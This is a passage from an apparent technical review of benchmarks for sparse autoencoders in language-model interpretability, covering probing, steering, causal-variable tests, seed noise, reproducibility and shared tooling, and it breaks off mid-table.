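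- On eight tasks whose test texts differed in kind from the training texts, SAE probes often lost more accuracy than logistic regression.

One of those eight tasks was to recognise the phrase "living room". A single latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English text, but only 0.64 after translation into French. It did not fire on the French phrase at all, so it represented the English phrase rather than a type of room.

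Kantamneni and colleagues investigated why Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes. The earlier probes took each latent's maximum over all the tokens of a text, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they switched to maxima, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 percent, but the baseline probes still used only one token. When they added a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7 percent. The companion post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes a recurring pattern in which promising SAE results vanished whenever the team tried hard to find a strong baseline.

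This is good evidence against using SAEs to build classifiers for known concepts, but weaker evidence about whether latents correspond to the model's features. As Kantamneni and colleagues point out, even a dictionary of the true features might give probes only a slight advantage.

### MIB: finding a variable inside a computation

Both of those benchmarks involve concepts that appear in text. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a general benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, instead tests whether a method can find a quantity that a model computes on the way to an answer. Its four tasks are completing sentences about who gave what to whom, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions from the ARC collection. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and one trained to contain a known circuit.

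MIB has two tracks. The circuit track tests methods for finding the smallest set of components and connections that reproduces a model's behaviour. SAEs are compared with other methods in the causal variable track, whose tasks include RAVEL's questions about cities.

In 17 + 25, for instance, the units add up to 12, so a person carries a one. If the model does this too, some part of its activation should hold the carry. The tester replaces the part the method identified with the same part from a run on 30 + 47, where nothing carries. If the method found the right part, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such edits that produce the predicted answer.

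Mueller and colleagues compared five ways of choosing what to copy. Distributed alignment search, which also supplied the upper reference for SAEBench's RAVEL test, learns new directions from the results of interventions. Three other methods learn a mask over existing units: the activation's raw entries (which the team calls neurons), its principal components, or SAE latents. The fifth method copies the whole vector. The table gives averages, in percent, over the layers of Gemma-2-2B for every method except principal components.

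| Variable | Alignment search | Neurons | SAE latents | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice: position of the answer | 77 | 63 | 51 | 44 |
| Multiple choice: the answer itself | 95 | 84 | 73 | 61 |
| ARC: position of the answer | 76 | 63 | 54 | 43 |
| ARC: the answer itself | 88 | 82 | 70 | 63 |
| Addition: the carry | 31 | 33 | 32 | 29 |
| City: country | 57 | 53 | 49 | 49 |
| City: continent | 75 | 66 | 64 | 48 |
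| City: language | 62 | 54 | 53 | 45 |

Alignment search should score highest, since it is the only method that builds its directions for the target variable. The comparison with neurons is more damaging to SAEs, because both masks are trained on the same examples and the SAE is supposed to offer better units to choose from. SAE latents scored below neurons on every row, though by only a point on two of them. Every method scored at chance on the carry variable, perhaps because Gemma splits numbers into single digits and has no such variable. When the best layer is used instead of the average across layers, SAEs scored slightly higher than neurons on continent (72 to 71) and language (59 to 58).

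MIB's result is consistent with SAEBench's finding that a single latent identifies labelled concepts better than a single entry of the activation. MIB scores only whether the edit works, so a mask can use hundreds of neurons without penalty, and an SAE does not score higher for concentrating a variable in a few latents. The number of neurons or latents would matter to a researcher who wants to read the mask as an explanation.

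A shortage of training data may also have hurt the SAEs, because they give the mask many more units to choose among. The multiple-choice task has only 110 training examples, while the city questions, where SAEs came closest to neurons, have 100,000. But ARC has over 2,000, and the SAEs were about as far behind neurons there as on the multiple-choice task.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, November 2025) reported the next published results on MIB, from a competition. One team entered the causal-variable track, with two methods that extend alignment search with non-linear functions. On Llama-3.1-8B, the better one raised the scores for continent, country and language from 75, 58 and 63 to 84, 70 and 72. Nobody submitted a new SAE, and the scores for SAE latents remained at 64, 50 and 55.

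A supervised method's high score may reflect what the method learned from the labels rather than what the model represents. Arad and colleagues cite work showing that non-linear methods can be flexible enough to find variables the model doesn't contain. An unsupervised dictionary is less prone to this problem, though a mask trained on labels is still somewhat prone to it.

### Google DeepMind's negative results

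In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which had released the Gemma Scope SAEs, reported testing SAEs on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. SAEs did worse than linear probes, which the team described as very effective and needing little compute. The team cited this result and parallel work when it announced that it was giving fundamental SAE research lower priority for the time being.

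The decision is significant because the team had put a lot of work into SAEs and had good reason to want them to work. However, it is not fully independent of the probing study. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda contributed to both, and both involved comparing SAEs with probes on concepts that were already labelled.

### Better latents, better labels or better SAEs?

AxBench's SAE results depend on a public description for each latent, so better descriptions might improve the steering. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tried this on Gemma-2-9B in *Steering LLMs?*. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for latents whose firing matched a tag. After removing rare tags and latents with little apparent effect on the model's output, they kept the 50 best matches in each forum and steered with those.

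On several forums, the steering scores were close to AxBench's score for LoRA, which was about 0.6 on this model. A control set of 100 randomly chosen latents with their Neuronpedia descriptions scored about as badly as in AxBench. This shows that the choice of latents and labels made a large difference, and that AxBench's figures underestimate what SAEs can do when the concept suits them.

The comparison between the SAE and LoRA scores doesn't show that SAEs have caught up with finetuning. The LoRA score is an average over AxBench's 500 concepts, while the SAE score covers only topics for which the SAE had a well-matched latent. These topics were probably easier, since prompting also scored higher on them than in AxBench. Prompting still scored higher than the SAEs, as Jørgensen and Hansen acknowledge. LoRA was also the weaker of the two finetuning methods that Wu and colleagues ran on this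 model.

Jørgensen and Hansen also write that they tuned the steering strength for each latent, whereas AxBench used one strength for all of them. But the AxBench paper by Wu and colleagues describes choosing the strength separately for every concept, so per-latent tuning can't explain the improvement.

Other researchers have kept Neuronpedia's labels and tried to predict which latents will steer well. Wang and colleagues selected latents by their effect on the model's confidence, which improved steering on all three of their models. The relative gain was smallest on Gemma-2-9B, where prompting has its largest lead. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) argue in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* that feature splitting hides useful latents from such rankings. A group of similar latents may steer equally well while only one of them ranks highly, so their method also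 considers a latent's neighbours. They report consistent gains over taking the top-ranked latents.

*From Input to Output* (September 2026) tests how much selecting latents can improve steering, using AxBench's concepts on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. A language model reads a description of what activates each latent and the effect of amplifying it, then judges whether the latent is suitable for steering. The filter discards the worst candidates first. Averaged over different amounts of discarding, the steering score rose 23 percent, from 0.140 for unfiltered latents to about 0.17. An earlier filter based on latents' effects on the output did slightly worse than no filter. Prompting scored 0.731 in AxBench's test at the same layer.

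Filtering also changes the task, because the average then covers only the remaining concepts, whereas prompting can attempt all 500. A higher average doesn't help someone who wants a model to write about baseball if the filter has discarded the baseball latent.

There is less evidence about newer SAE designs. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their probing tasks on eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, using SAEs that the SAEBench team had trained. Scores rose slightly with publication date, but the trend was small compared with the differences between individual SAEs and was not statistically significant. AxBench's original comparison used only Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs, so it didn't test whether other designs, such as Matryoshka SAEs, would steer better.

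### Finding concepts nobody has labelled

All of these comparisons start from a known concept, and *Position* (2025) argues that they therefore miss what SAEs are for, which is discovering unknown concepts. Probing and steering require a person to supply the concept, so nobody can train a probe for one that nobody has thought of. Discovery aims to find such concepts, as when an auditor looks for an unforeseen cue that biases a model's decisions, or a medical researcher looks for something in patients' records that predicts an illness.

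This is a sound reason not to generalize the results above to every use of SAEs. But one of AxBench's findings still applies when researchers use SAEs to look for unknown concepts. Detection was poor when researchers relied on a latent's description, and they needed labelled texts to find a better latent. A researcher looking for unknown concepts has no such texts. If the description is misleading, the discovery may be too, unless the researcher checks it by reading many examples or running an experiment.

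Kantamneni and colleagues made two discoveries of this kind. One of their datasets contains sentences labelled as grammatical or not, and a latent that seemed to fire on ungrammatical text often did not match the labels. Many of the disputed sentences were in fact ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models marked 25 percent of the labels as wrong, although human judges in an earlier study had disagreed with only 13 percent. In a second dataset, which mixes human writing with text from ChatGPT, one of the best latents fired mainly on punctuation. The ChatGPT texts were more likely to end with a full stop, so any classifier could use that difference as a shortcut.

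The team later reproduced both results with ordinary logistic regression. For the second, they ran the classifier over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation. So a supervised baseline can exist even for an unknown concept, if that concept is a cue that helps predict a known label. The defence fully applies only when there are no relevant labels.

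Still, the SAE revealed the flaw first in both cases, and a flaw is easier to find with a second method once it is known. Kantamneni and colleagues also note that a probe yields one direction, which may blend several cues, while an SAE lists them separately. Two cases are too few to show how much this helps. A proper test would plant several hidden flaws in a dataset, give comparable teams different tools and the same number of hours, and count the flaws each team finds. The tools would include SAEs and other methods that need no labels, such as having a language model read the texts and suggest patterns.

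### What a fair comparison has to hold fixed

Several of the disagreements above arose because two methods worked under different conditions. A shared interface can prevent this if it fixes four things.

A fair comparison tests every method on the same data, down to the individual concepts and tokens. Jørgensen and Hansen's SAEs and AxBench's LoRA models were tested on different concepts, so their scores can't be ranked against each other. In Anthropic's comparison, the apparent advantage of SAE probes shrank once the competing probe could also make good use of every token. MIB goes furthest in controlling the data, with a fixed counterpart for every input and a private test set.

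Methods can use labels at several stages, and a comparison needs to state each one. An SAE trains without labels, but using 144 labelled texts to choose its latent raised its AUC from 0.695 to 0.917. It would be unfair to compare the lower score with that of a probe trained on those texts and attribute the gap to the SAE's dictionary. A benchmark could report both SAE scores, as AxBench does, so that readers can separate the quality of the latents from the quality of their descriptions.

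The tuning budget matters because SAE methods have many settings to choose, such as the width, sparsity, layer, number of latents and steering strength. Comparing the best of 50 SAE probes with a single logistic regression would favour the SAEs by luck alone. Kantamneni and colleagues allowed ten settings for each baseline classifier and used validation data to choose among the methods. Mueller and colleagues did not exhaustively tune any method, so better tuning might improve their results for SAEs or for the other methods.

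Access to the model is the hardest condition to equalise. Prompting requires only the ability to send text, finetuning requires permission to train the model, and using an SAE requires the model's internal activations and a trained dictionary. Prompting also benefits from the model's training to follow instructions. Removing that advantage would make the test less realistic, because people who want to control a model can prompt it. But a benchmark could add conditions in which prompting is known to be vulnerable. Wu and colleagues mention jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model ignore its instructions, yet their steering test uses ordinary requests that a model would normally follow.

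## Repeated runs: why the same comparison gives different answers

Two groups can use the same data, labels and tuning budget and still disagree about which SAE is better. Test scores depend partly on chance, and so do the latents an SAE learns. The code that defines the tests also changes between releases.

### Noise in the tests

SAEBench's scores depend partly on random draws, such as which 1,000 latents the interpretability judge sees. To measure the effect, Chanin ran six of the suite's evaluations five times each on one Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed. He also turned off the reuse of stored activations so that each run was independent. Since the SAE was the same every time, any spread in its scores is reseed noise, which comes from the test alone.

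The table gives some of the results. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the average, and the last column uses a formula explained below.

| Metric | Average | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
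| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 2.8% | 0.075 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.025 | 0.010 | 39% | 0.039 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.010 | 2.8% | 0.039 |

The 39 percent for TPP at 10 latents is high only because the average score there is so close to zero. The standard deviation is 0.010 whether the test ablates 10 latents or 500. Still, at 10 latents the smallest reliable difference is larger than the SAE's score, so a single run is not enough to distinguish this SAE from one that scored zero.

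RAVEL's disentanglement score varies much less between runs than the two scores it averages. The cause score has a standard deviation of 0.019 and the isolation score 0.018. If their errors were independent, the average would have a standard deviation of about 0.013, but it is only 0.001. The errors must therefore almost cancel, with runs whose edits change the target attribute more often also disturbing the other attributes more often. Measuring cause or isolation separately therefore requires several runs.

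Chanin also repeated the interpretability test with the same 1,000 latents each time. This lowered the standard deviation from 0.004 to 0.002, so the language model that judges the descriptions is fairly consistent. That weakens one argument for CE-Bench, which replaced the judge partly because a judge's answers can vary between runs.

Karvonen and colleagues required SAEBench's metrics to be deterministic. Fixing the random seed helps achieve this, but it only hides the noise, because another seed would produce a different score.

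### The smallest reliable difference

Suppose a researcher tests two equally good SAEs once each. If each score has standard deviation σ, the difference between them has standard deviation σ√2. If σ were known exactly, 95 percent of such differences would be smaller than 2.77σ (1.96 × √2 × σ).

Chanin had only an estimate of σ, called s, from five runs. The t-distribution allows for the uncertainty in that estimate. With five runs it has four degrees of freedom, and 2.776 replaces 1.96:

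```
smallest reliable difference = 2.776 × √2 × s = 3.93 s
```

For SCR with 10 ablated latents, s is 0.008 and the smallest reliable difference is 0.031. The two Gemma Scope SAEs compared earlier averaged 0.287 and 0.174, a gap of 0.113, so a single run of each would almost certainly have ranked them correctly. With 500 ablated latents, their gap was 0.049, below the smallest reliable difference of 0.086, so single runs could easily have reversed the order.

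Repeating the test on each SAE and averaging the scores makes smaller differences detectable. With S runs per SAE, the formula is:

```
smallest reliable difference = t × √(2/S) × s
```

Here t comes from the t-distribution with 2S − 2 degrees of freedom, where S is the number of runs per SAE. With three runs, t is 2.776 and the result is 2.27s. With five, t is 2.306 and the result is 1.46s. For SCR with 10 latents, these results are differences of 0.018 and 0.012.

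Chanin gives this formula too, but with multipliers of roughly 1.6 and 1.0. Leaving out the factor of √2 gives these values, so they are probably a mistake. A researcher who ran each test five times and used a multiplier of 1.0 would wrongly find a reliable difference between equally good SAEs about 15 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

The noise also differs between the four SAEs Chanin tested. In his tables, the standard deviation for SCR with 500 latents ranges from 0.007 on a Llama-3.1-8B SAE to 0.060 on a GPT-2 small SAE. Chanin says that the standard deviation varies by up to about a factor of two between SAEs, but that is true only of SCR with 10 latents, where it ranges from 0.005 to 0.009. Estimates from five runs are rough, but a ninefold gap is a good reason to measure the noise again for each new SAE, as Chanin recommends for careful comparisons.

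Comparing many scores also produces false alarms. The 95 percent standard allows one in 20, so a researcher who compares two equally good SAEs on 34 scores should expect one or two differences that look reliable.

### The same training data, different latents

Repeating a test doesn't show what would happen if someone trained the SAE again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets their initial weights. They looked for latents that appeared in both SAEs of a pair.

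They matched the latents one to one, as the MCC does on synthetic data, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A latent counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

By this definition, two SAEs with about 32,000 latents, trained on one layer of Pythia-160M, shared only 42 percent of their latents. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent. Even among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35 percent of the latents in each had no match in any of the other eight.

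Some of the unmatched latents are easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model's description of it scored 0.865. Its closest available partner in the other SAE fired on small groups of characters inside longer words, and the two had a similarity of only 0.10. But on average, latents that appeared in more of the SAEs had better descriptions.

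This could make a benchmark score depend heavily on luck in training. In sparse probing with k = 1, each task uses a single latent. If one training run produces a clean latent for "accountant" and another does not, the second SAE will score lower on that task even though both were trained with the same recipe.

*Position* proposes a standard measure of this consistency, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). It works like the MCC from the synthetic benchmark, but compares the decoder directions of two trained SAEs instead of comparing one SAE with the true features. If three pairs of latents have similarities of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.20, the PW-MCC is their average, 0.71. This average can hide a group of latents with no real counterpart in the other SAE, so it helps to report the spread as well.

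TopK SAEs with about 16,000 latents on Pythia-160M reached a PW-MCC of about 0.80. Common latents were much more consistent than rare ones, with an average similarity of 0.96 for the few that fired most often and 0.51 for those that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens. More similar pairs also tended to have more similar meanings. When a language model rated how alike the descriptions of paired latents were on a scale from 1 to 10, pairs with a similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and those between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1.

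The two papers disagree about which designs are most consistent. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU and Gated SAEs on GPT-2 shared more latents between runs than TopK SAEs did. In *Position*, TopK and BatchTopK were the most consistent, and the ReLU design scored lower because many of its latents were rarely active. The experiments used different language models, measures and training lengths, so they don't support a general ranking of designs by consistency. *Position* also picked the settings for each design that gave the highest PW-MCC, so its figure of 0.80 is closer to a best case than to what a typical SAE would achieve.

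It is also unclear how much the inconsistency matters. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that latents which change between seeds contribute little to reconstruction or prediction. These latents also tend to lie in small, reproducible regions of activation space. Different runs may therefore capture much the same information but divide it up differently. That would reassure someone who wants an accurate reconstruction more than someone who wants to claim that the model has a particular feature.

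Low consistency does not always mean that the latents are wrong. In one synthetic experiment in *Position*, the SAEs had twice as many latents as there were true features. Each SAE matched the true features well, with an MCC of 0.95, but the PW-MCC between SAEs was only 0.77, because several latents could represent the same feature and different runs learned different ones. Conversely, two SAEs that both learned "red triangle" in place of "red" and "triangle" would agree perfectly on a latent that misrepresents the model.

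The public Gemma Scope SAEs can't be used to answer these questions because they all started from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned this from Google DeepMind's interpretability team.

### Choosing between close variants

Chanin measured how much the training seed affects benchmark results, using three training runs of each of the four Matryoshka variants mentioned earlier. He tested all 12 SAEs at nine points during training and split the variation in each score into three parts: differences between variants, differences between seeds for the same variant, and changes over the course of a run.

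| Metric | Variant | Training seed | Point in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| Automated interpretability | 16% | 11% | 72% |
| SCR, 10 latents | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 5% | 71% | 24% |

Some of the variation would appear to come from the variants even if all the scores were random. Chanin simulated this 5,000 times and found that the variants' share exceeded 20 percent in fewer than one simulation in 1,000. He used 20 percent as his cut-off for a reliable difference. Seven of the 34 metrics passed: sae-probes with one and five latents, RAVEL's disentanglement score, and four measures from the reconstruction test. Three of those four (squared error, explained variance and cosine similarity) measure nearly the same thing, so fewer than seven of the successes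 are independent.

On nine of the 34 metrics, each of the three training seeds produced a different winner. These include sparse probing with one latent, and SCR and TPP with 10 latents. This illustrates the risk of training each variant only once, but it is weak evidence by itself. As Chanin acknowledges, if the winners were random, all three would differ about 38 percent of the time.

The variants may be equally good at what a metric measures, so a metric that fails to separate them isn't necessarily faulty. The method is also somewhat strict, because it counts real improvement during training as part of the variation against which it compares differences between variants. But the experiment does show that a researcher who trained each variant once and picked the winner on one of the weaker metrics would often choose a variant that won because of its random seed.

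Testing one SAE repeatedly during training doesn't reveal this problem. In a separate experiment with four very different SAEs, each trained once, Chanin compared the spread in scores between SAEs with the fluctuations within each run. For sparse probing with one latent, the spread was about four times the size of the fluctuations, so the metric looked good. But if a latent that scores well by chance appears early and persists, it raises the SAE's score at every later point, just as a better design would. A second training run is needed to distinguish the two.

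### Training for longer can lower a score

Training length can also change the result. The four very different SAEs were BatchTopK and Matryoshka designs with L0 values of 50 and 100, each trained on 1.5 billion tokens. The table shows how scores changed per billion tokens for the two with an L0 of 50, leaving out the first 100 million tokens.

| Latents ablated | TPP, BatchTopK | TPP, Matryoshka | SCR, BatchTopK | SCR, Matryoshka |
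|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.010 | +0.025 | −0.065 | +0.005 |
| 20 | −0.017 | +0.002 | −0.065 | +0.008 |
| 50 | −0.048 | −0.021 | −0.077 | −0.025 |
| 500 | −0.030 | −0.026 | −0.038 | −0.066 |

With 500 ablated latents, TPP and SCR fell for all four SAEs as training continued. With 10 ablated latents, SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs. At the rate in the table, an extra 500 million tokens of training would lower the BatchTopK SAE's SCR score by about 0.033, slightly more than the smallest reliable difference for a single run. A comparison could therefore favour an SAE trained for 500 million tokens over one trained for a billion only because it was trained on fewer tokens.

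Chanin treats these declines as a sign that the metrics are faulty and as one reason to avoid both tests. His evidence against TPP is weaker than his summary suggests. He writes that TPP fails at its standard setting because scores get worse with training, but with 10 ablated latents, scores improved for all four SAEs.

The argument also assumes that training makes an SAE better in every way. Karvonen and colleagues noted in the beta's release post that feature absorption increases with training time. If latents for general concepts develop more gaps as a result, a test that depends on those latents could reasonably give a lower score. That might explain part of the decline in SCR, though nobody has tested it. Chanin's synthetic results don't depend on this assumption, so they are a stronger reason to distrust the larger settings.

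The release post also reported that SAEBench's metrics increased on average during training. Its example used SCR with 10 latents, as Chanin did, but on layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B instead of layer 12. Both findings can be right, because the SAEs differed in layer, design and training length.

Ghosh and colleagues trained separate SAEs on random samples of 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million. On Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction with the smaller samples was close to its level with 500 million, and sparse probing also changed little. SCR, RAVEL and absorption went up and down as the amount of data increased, and SAEs trained on less data often beat the full version on absorption. Some of this variation may be the kind of noise that Chanin measured.

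The latents took much longer to settle. After 5 million activations, only 2 percent of latents in BatchTopK SAEs closely matched a latent in the fully trained version, and after 50 million, 29 percent did. An SAE can therefore come close to its final benchmark scores before most of its latents have settled. A short run may be enough to compare reconstruction, but it is a poor basis for claims about individual latents.

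An SAE's scores also depend on which activations it trains on. Ghosh and colleagues compared training on random samples with training on samples chosen to be as spread out as possible in activation space. SAEs trained on the spread-out samples had higher automated interpretability scores in 79 percent of matched comparisons, while those trained on random samples generally did better on reconstruction, SCR, TPP and RAVEL.

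### Changing the baseline and the metric together

ReLU SAEs had less feature absorption than newer designs in SAEBench's beta, but the most of any design in version 1.0, after the team changed how it trained them. Karvonen and colleagues attributed the early result to dead latents, which makes sense because a latent for "short" can take over the "starts with S" feature only if it fires. If it is dead, either the general "starts with S" latent fires on "short" as it should, or the SAE loses the information about the first letter. SAEBench's absorption score doesn't penalise that loss, so an SAE with many dead latents can look better in both cases.

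The definition of absorption had also changed. The beta counted a token only if the main latents for its first letter failed to identify that letter. Another latent also had to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.025 with the probe's direction and contribute at least 40 percent of the activation's component along that direction. Version 1.0 dropped these requirements to measure partial absorption and cases where several latents share the feature.

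Suppose the activation for a word measures 10 along the "starts with S" direction, with 7 coming from the main latent and 3 from another latent. Under the beta's rules this is not absorption, because 3 is less than 40 percent of 10. In version 1.0 the word gets an absorption score of 3/(3 + 7) = 0.3. Version 1.0 also subtracts the final score from 1, so higher values are better, whereas lower values were better in the beta. Scores from the two releases are therefore not directly comparable.

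Because the training recipe and the metric both changed, the reversal alone can't show how much each contributed. The team's explanation, based on inspecting the SAEs, is plausible. A direct check would be to score the old ReLU SAEs with the new definition and the new ones with the old definition.

RAVEL also changed between the releases. The beta used a probe to choose which latents to edit, and version 1.0 trains a mask to do it, so their scores are not comparable.

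### Software that fails or limits a test

Even with the right version of a metric, the code may not run. When Chanin tried RAVEL with version 5.6.2 of transformers, a widely used library for running language models, every run failed. SAEBench's code worked only if each layer of Gemma-2-2B returned its activations inside a list-like container, but the newer version of the library returned them directly. Chanin had to write a patch before he could run the test.

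RAVEL's data and prompts in SAEBench are also written for Gemma-2-2B, so Chanin could not include the test for his SAEs on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. He measured RAVEL's low noise on only two SAEs, both for the same layer of the same language model, which limits what researchers can conclude from it.

A setting that changes the score without causing an error is more dangerous than a crash, because the user may not notice it. For example, raising the batch size used to train SCR's probes from the standard 16 to 64 lowered SCR's correlation with the SAEs' true quality from 0.79 to 0.54 on Chanin's synthetic data. Two researchers who used different batch sizes could therefore both report "SCR with 10 latents" after running noticeably different tests.

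### A successful reproduction

SAEBench's results reproduce when the SAE, metric and settings are the same. Chanin averaged each score over five runs for a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents, then compared the averages to the SAEBench team's published scores for that SAE. The table shows seven of the nine scores he checked.

| Metric | Chanin's average | Published score |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.756 | 0.760 |
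| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.871 | 0.878 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.820 | 0.828 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.287 | 0.284 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.302 | 0.344 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.037 | 0.025 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.400 | 0.394 |

Eight of the nine scores were within 0.012 of the published ones, and SCR with 500 latents was 0.042 lower. The interpretability score, for example, differs by 0.008 and has a standard deviation of 0.003, although Chanin describes every difference as well within one standard deviation of his own runs. But one standard deviation is too strict a limit for comparing an average of five runs with what was presumably a single published run. The t-distribution gives a limit of about three standard deviations, and all nine differences are below it.

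This is good evidence that the published scores don't depend on one particular computer or run. The check is not fully independent, because Chanin helped write SAEBench and used its code. It also leaves out RAVEL and absorption, the two tests that changed most between releases.

### What others need in order to repeat a comparison

Published comparisons often give a design's name, its width, its L0 and a single score. To repeat one and judge whether the result is reliable, other researchers also need:

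- The SAEs themselves, with their measured L0, their share of dead latents, and the number, source and order of the activations they trained on.
- The number of training seeds for each design and the score for each seed, along with how the researchers chose the final settings and checkpoints.
- The number of test runs for each SAE and the standard deviation between them.
- The release of SAEBench, the versions of the libraries it uses, and the name and date of any commercial language model that acted as a judge.
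- Every setting that affects the score, such as the number of latents probed or ablated, the probe's batch size and the absorption thresholds.
- The same information for the baselines, which should come from the same training code as the new design.

A paper that makes claims about particular latents should also show how often those latents reappear when the SAE is retrained. *Position* recommends routinely reporting PW-MCC, preferably broken down by how often latents fire, because the average can be high even when rarely firing latents are inconsistent across runs.

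Most of this takes no extra compute to report. Repeated test runs are also fairly cheap. Chanin's study of reseed noise, with five runs on each of four SAEs, took about 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 and about $30 in OpenAI fees. Repeated training takes more time per SAE, at about three hours each for his Matryoshka variants, or 36 hours for all 12. For a paper that claims one close variant is better than another, extra training runs are a better use of a limited budget than repeated tests, because retesting a single SAE can't show whether its training run was lucky.

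## The record of use: how shared tools have affected research

A researcher with a new SAE design no longer has to build everything needed to test it, because others have published training code, SAEs for comparison, the tests and the scores of earlier designs. Comparing designs now takes much less work, but two studies from 2025 show that researchers can run the standard tests and still draw conclusions that the scores don't support.

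### The tools and their maintainers

SAEBench works directly with two open-source training libraries, dictionary_learning and *SAELens* (Bloom, Tigges and colleagues, 2024). The SAEBench team used dictionary_learning for its own SAEs. SAELens can also load SAEs that other groups have released. Its package page, *SAE Lens*, lists Joseph Bloom and David Chanin as maintainers. The organisation Decode Research hosts the library on GitHub and also hosts the code for Chanin's audit. Three of the library's four credited authors (Bloom, Chanin and Curt Tigges) also co-wrote SAEBench, so much of this infrastructure depends on the same few people.

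The largest released SAEs in SAEBench's results have up to 1 million latents and come from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope. Google DeepMind followed it with Gemma Scope 2 in 2025, and Llama Scope is a similar collection for Llama-3.1-8B. The SAEBench team published its own SAEs on Hugging Face in six collections, one for each combination of two language models and three widths. For some TopK and ReLU SAEs, the team also released copies saved during training.

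Neuronpedia, the website that supplied AxBench's descriptions of latents, has a browser for SAEBench results where readers can plot metrics for more than 200 SAEs. It keeps the beta and version 1.0 results as separate releases, so readers can still look up the early ReLU absorption scores that later reversed. The team also publishes the scores as files, with a notebook that redraws the paper's plots from them.

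### From a new design to a published comparison

Suppose a researcher thinks that a different sparsity penalty would reduce feature absorption. With the shared tools, the work has four steps:

1. Train the SAEs. The researcher changes the penalty in one of SAEBench's training scripts and trains six SAEs at different L0 values. According to the documentation of *SAE Bench*, the scripts can reproduce the team's own SAEs deterministically, so the new SAEs can train on the same data in the same order.
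2. Connect them to the tests. The software accepts any SAE that has an encoding function, a decoding function and a few settings. For SAEs trained with dictionary_learning, the researcher only has to give the name of the Hugging Face collection.
3. Run the tests. A script runs them with the same default settings as the paper.
4. Plot the results. A notebook draws the new scores next to those of a baseline.

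Reusing the published baselines saves the most computing. Seven designs at six L0 values make 42 SAEs for a single width. At about 115 minutes per SAE, retesting them would take about 80 hours on one consumer graphics card, plus the time to train them.

This saving depends on using the same language model, layer, width, training data and release of the tests. To study another language model, a researcher has to train new baselines, set a batch size for that model and, for RAVEL, specify where in the model to make the edit. The researcher still has to decide which metrics to report and how many times to repeat the training, and check that each baseline is sound.

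### Who uses SAEBench

At least six papers from 2025 used SAEBench's tests, SAEs or published scores. Bussmann and colleagues and Kantamneni and colleagues used its SAEs, Gulko and colleagues used its scores, and Wang and colleagues used its interpretability test. The other two are the studies of whitening and of compressed models described below. All six are about evaluating, improving or reusing SAEs, and such papers are expected to use SAEBench, so they don't show what share of SAE research relies on it.

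Researchers were still reporting SCR and TPP when Chanin advised against them in May 2026. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists scores from that month for four designs in its table *Sparse Autoencoder Evaluation on Pythia-160M activations SAEBench downstream performance* (2026). Their TPP scores span 0.013, from 0.031 to 0.044. On the Gemma Scope SAE that Chanin tested repeatedly, a difference between two single TPP scores was reliable only if it reached 0.039 with 500 latents ablated, or 0.083 with 50. The noise may be lower on Pythia-160M, but these TPP scores are probably too close to rank the designs.

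### Data whitening: a gain that partly survives

In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (November 2025), Ashwin Sarawatula and David Klindt tested whether training SAEs on whitened activations improves them. For example, if activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 0.5 along another, whitening divides the values along the first axis by 10 and those along the second by 0.5.

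Sarawatula and Klindt trained ReLU and TopK SAEs with and without whitening. They used SAEBench's training settings and the same layers of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M as the SAEBench team. The settings they list give 12 matched pairs of ReLU SAEs and eight of TopK SAEs. The table shows average scores for the five metrics they chose.

| Metric | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
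| Loss recovered | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
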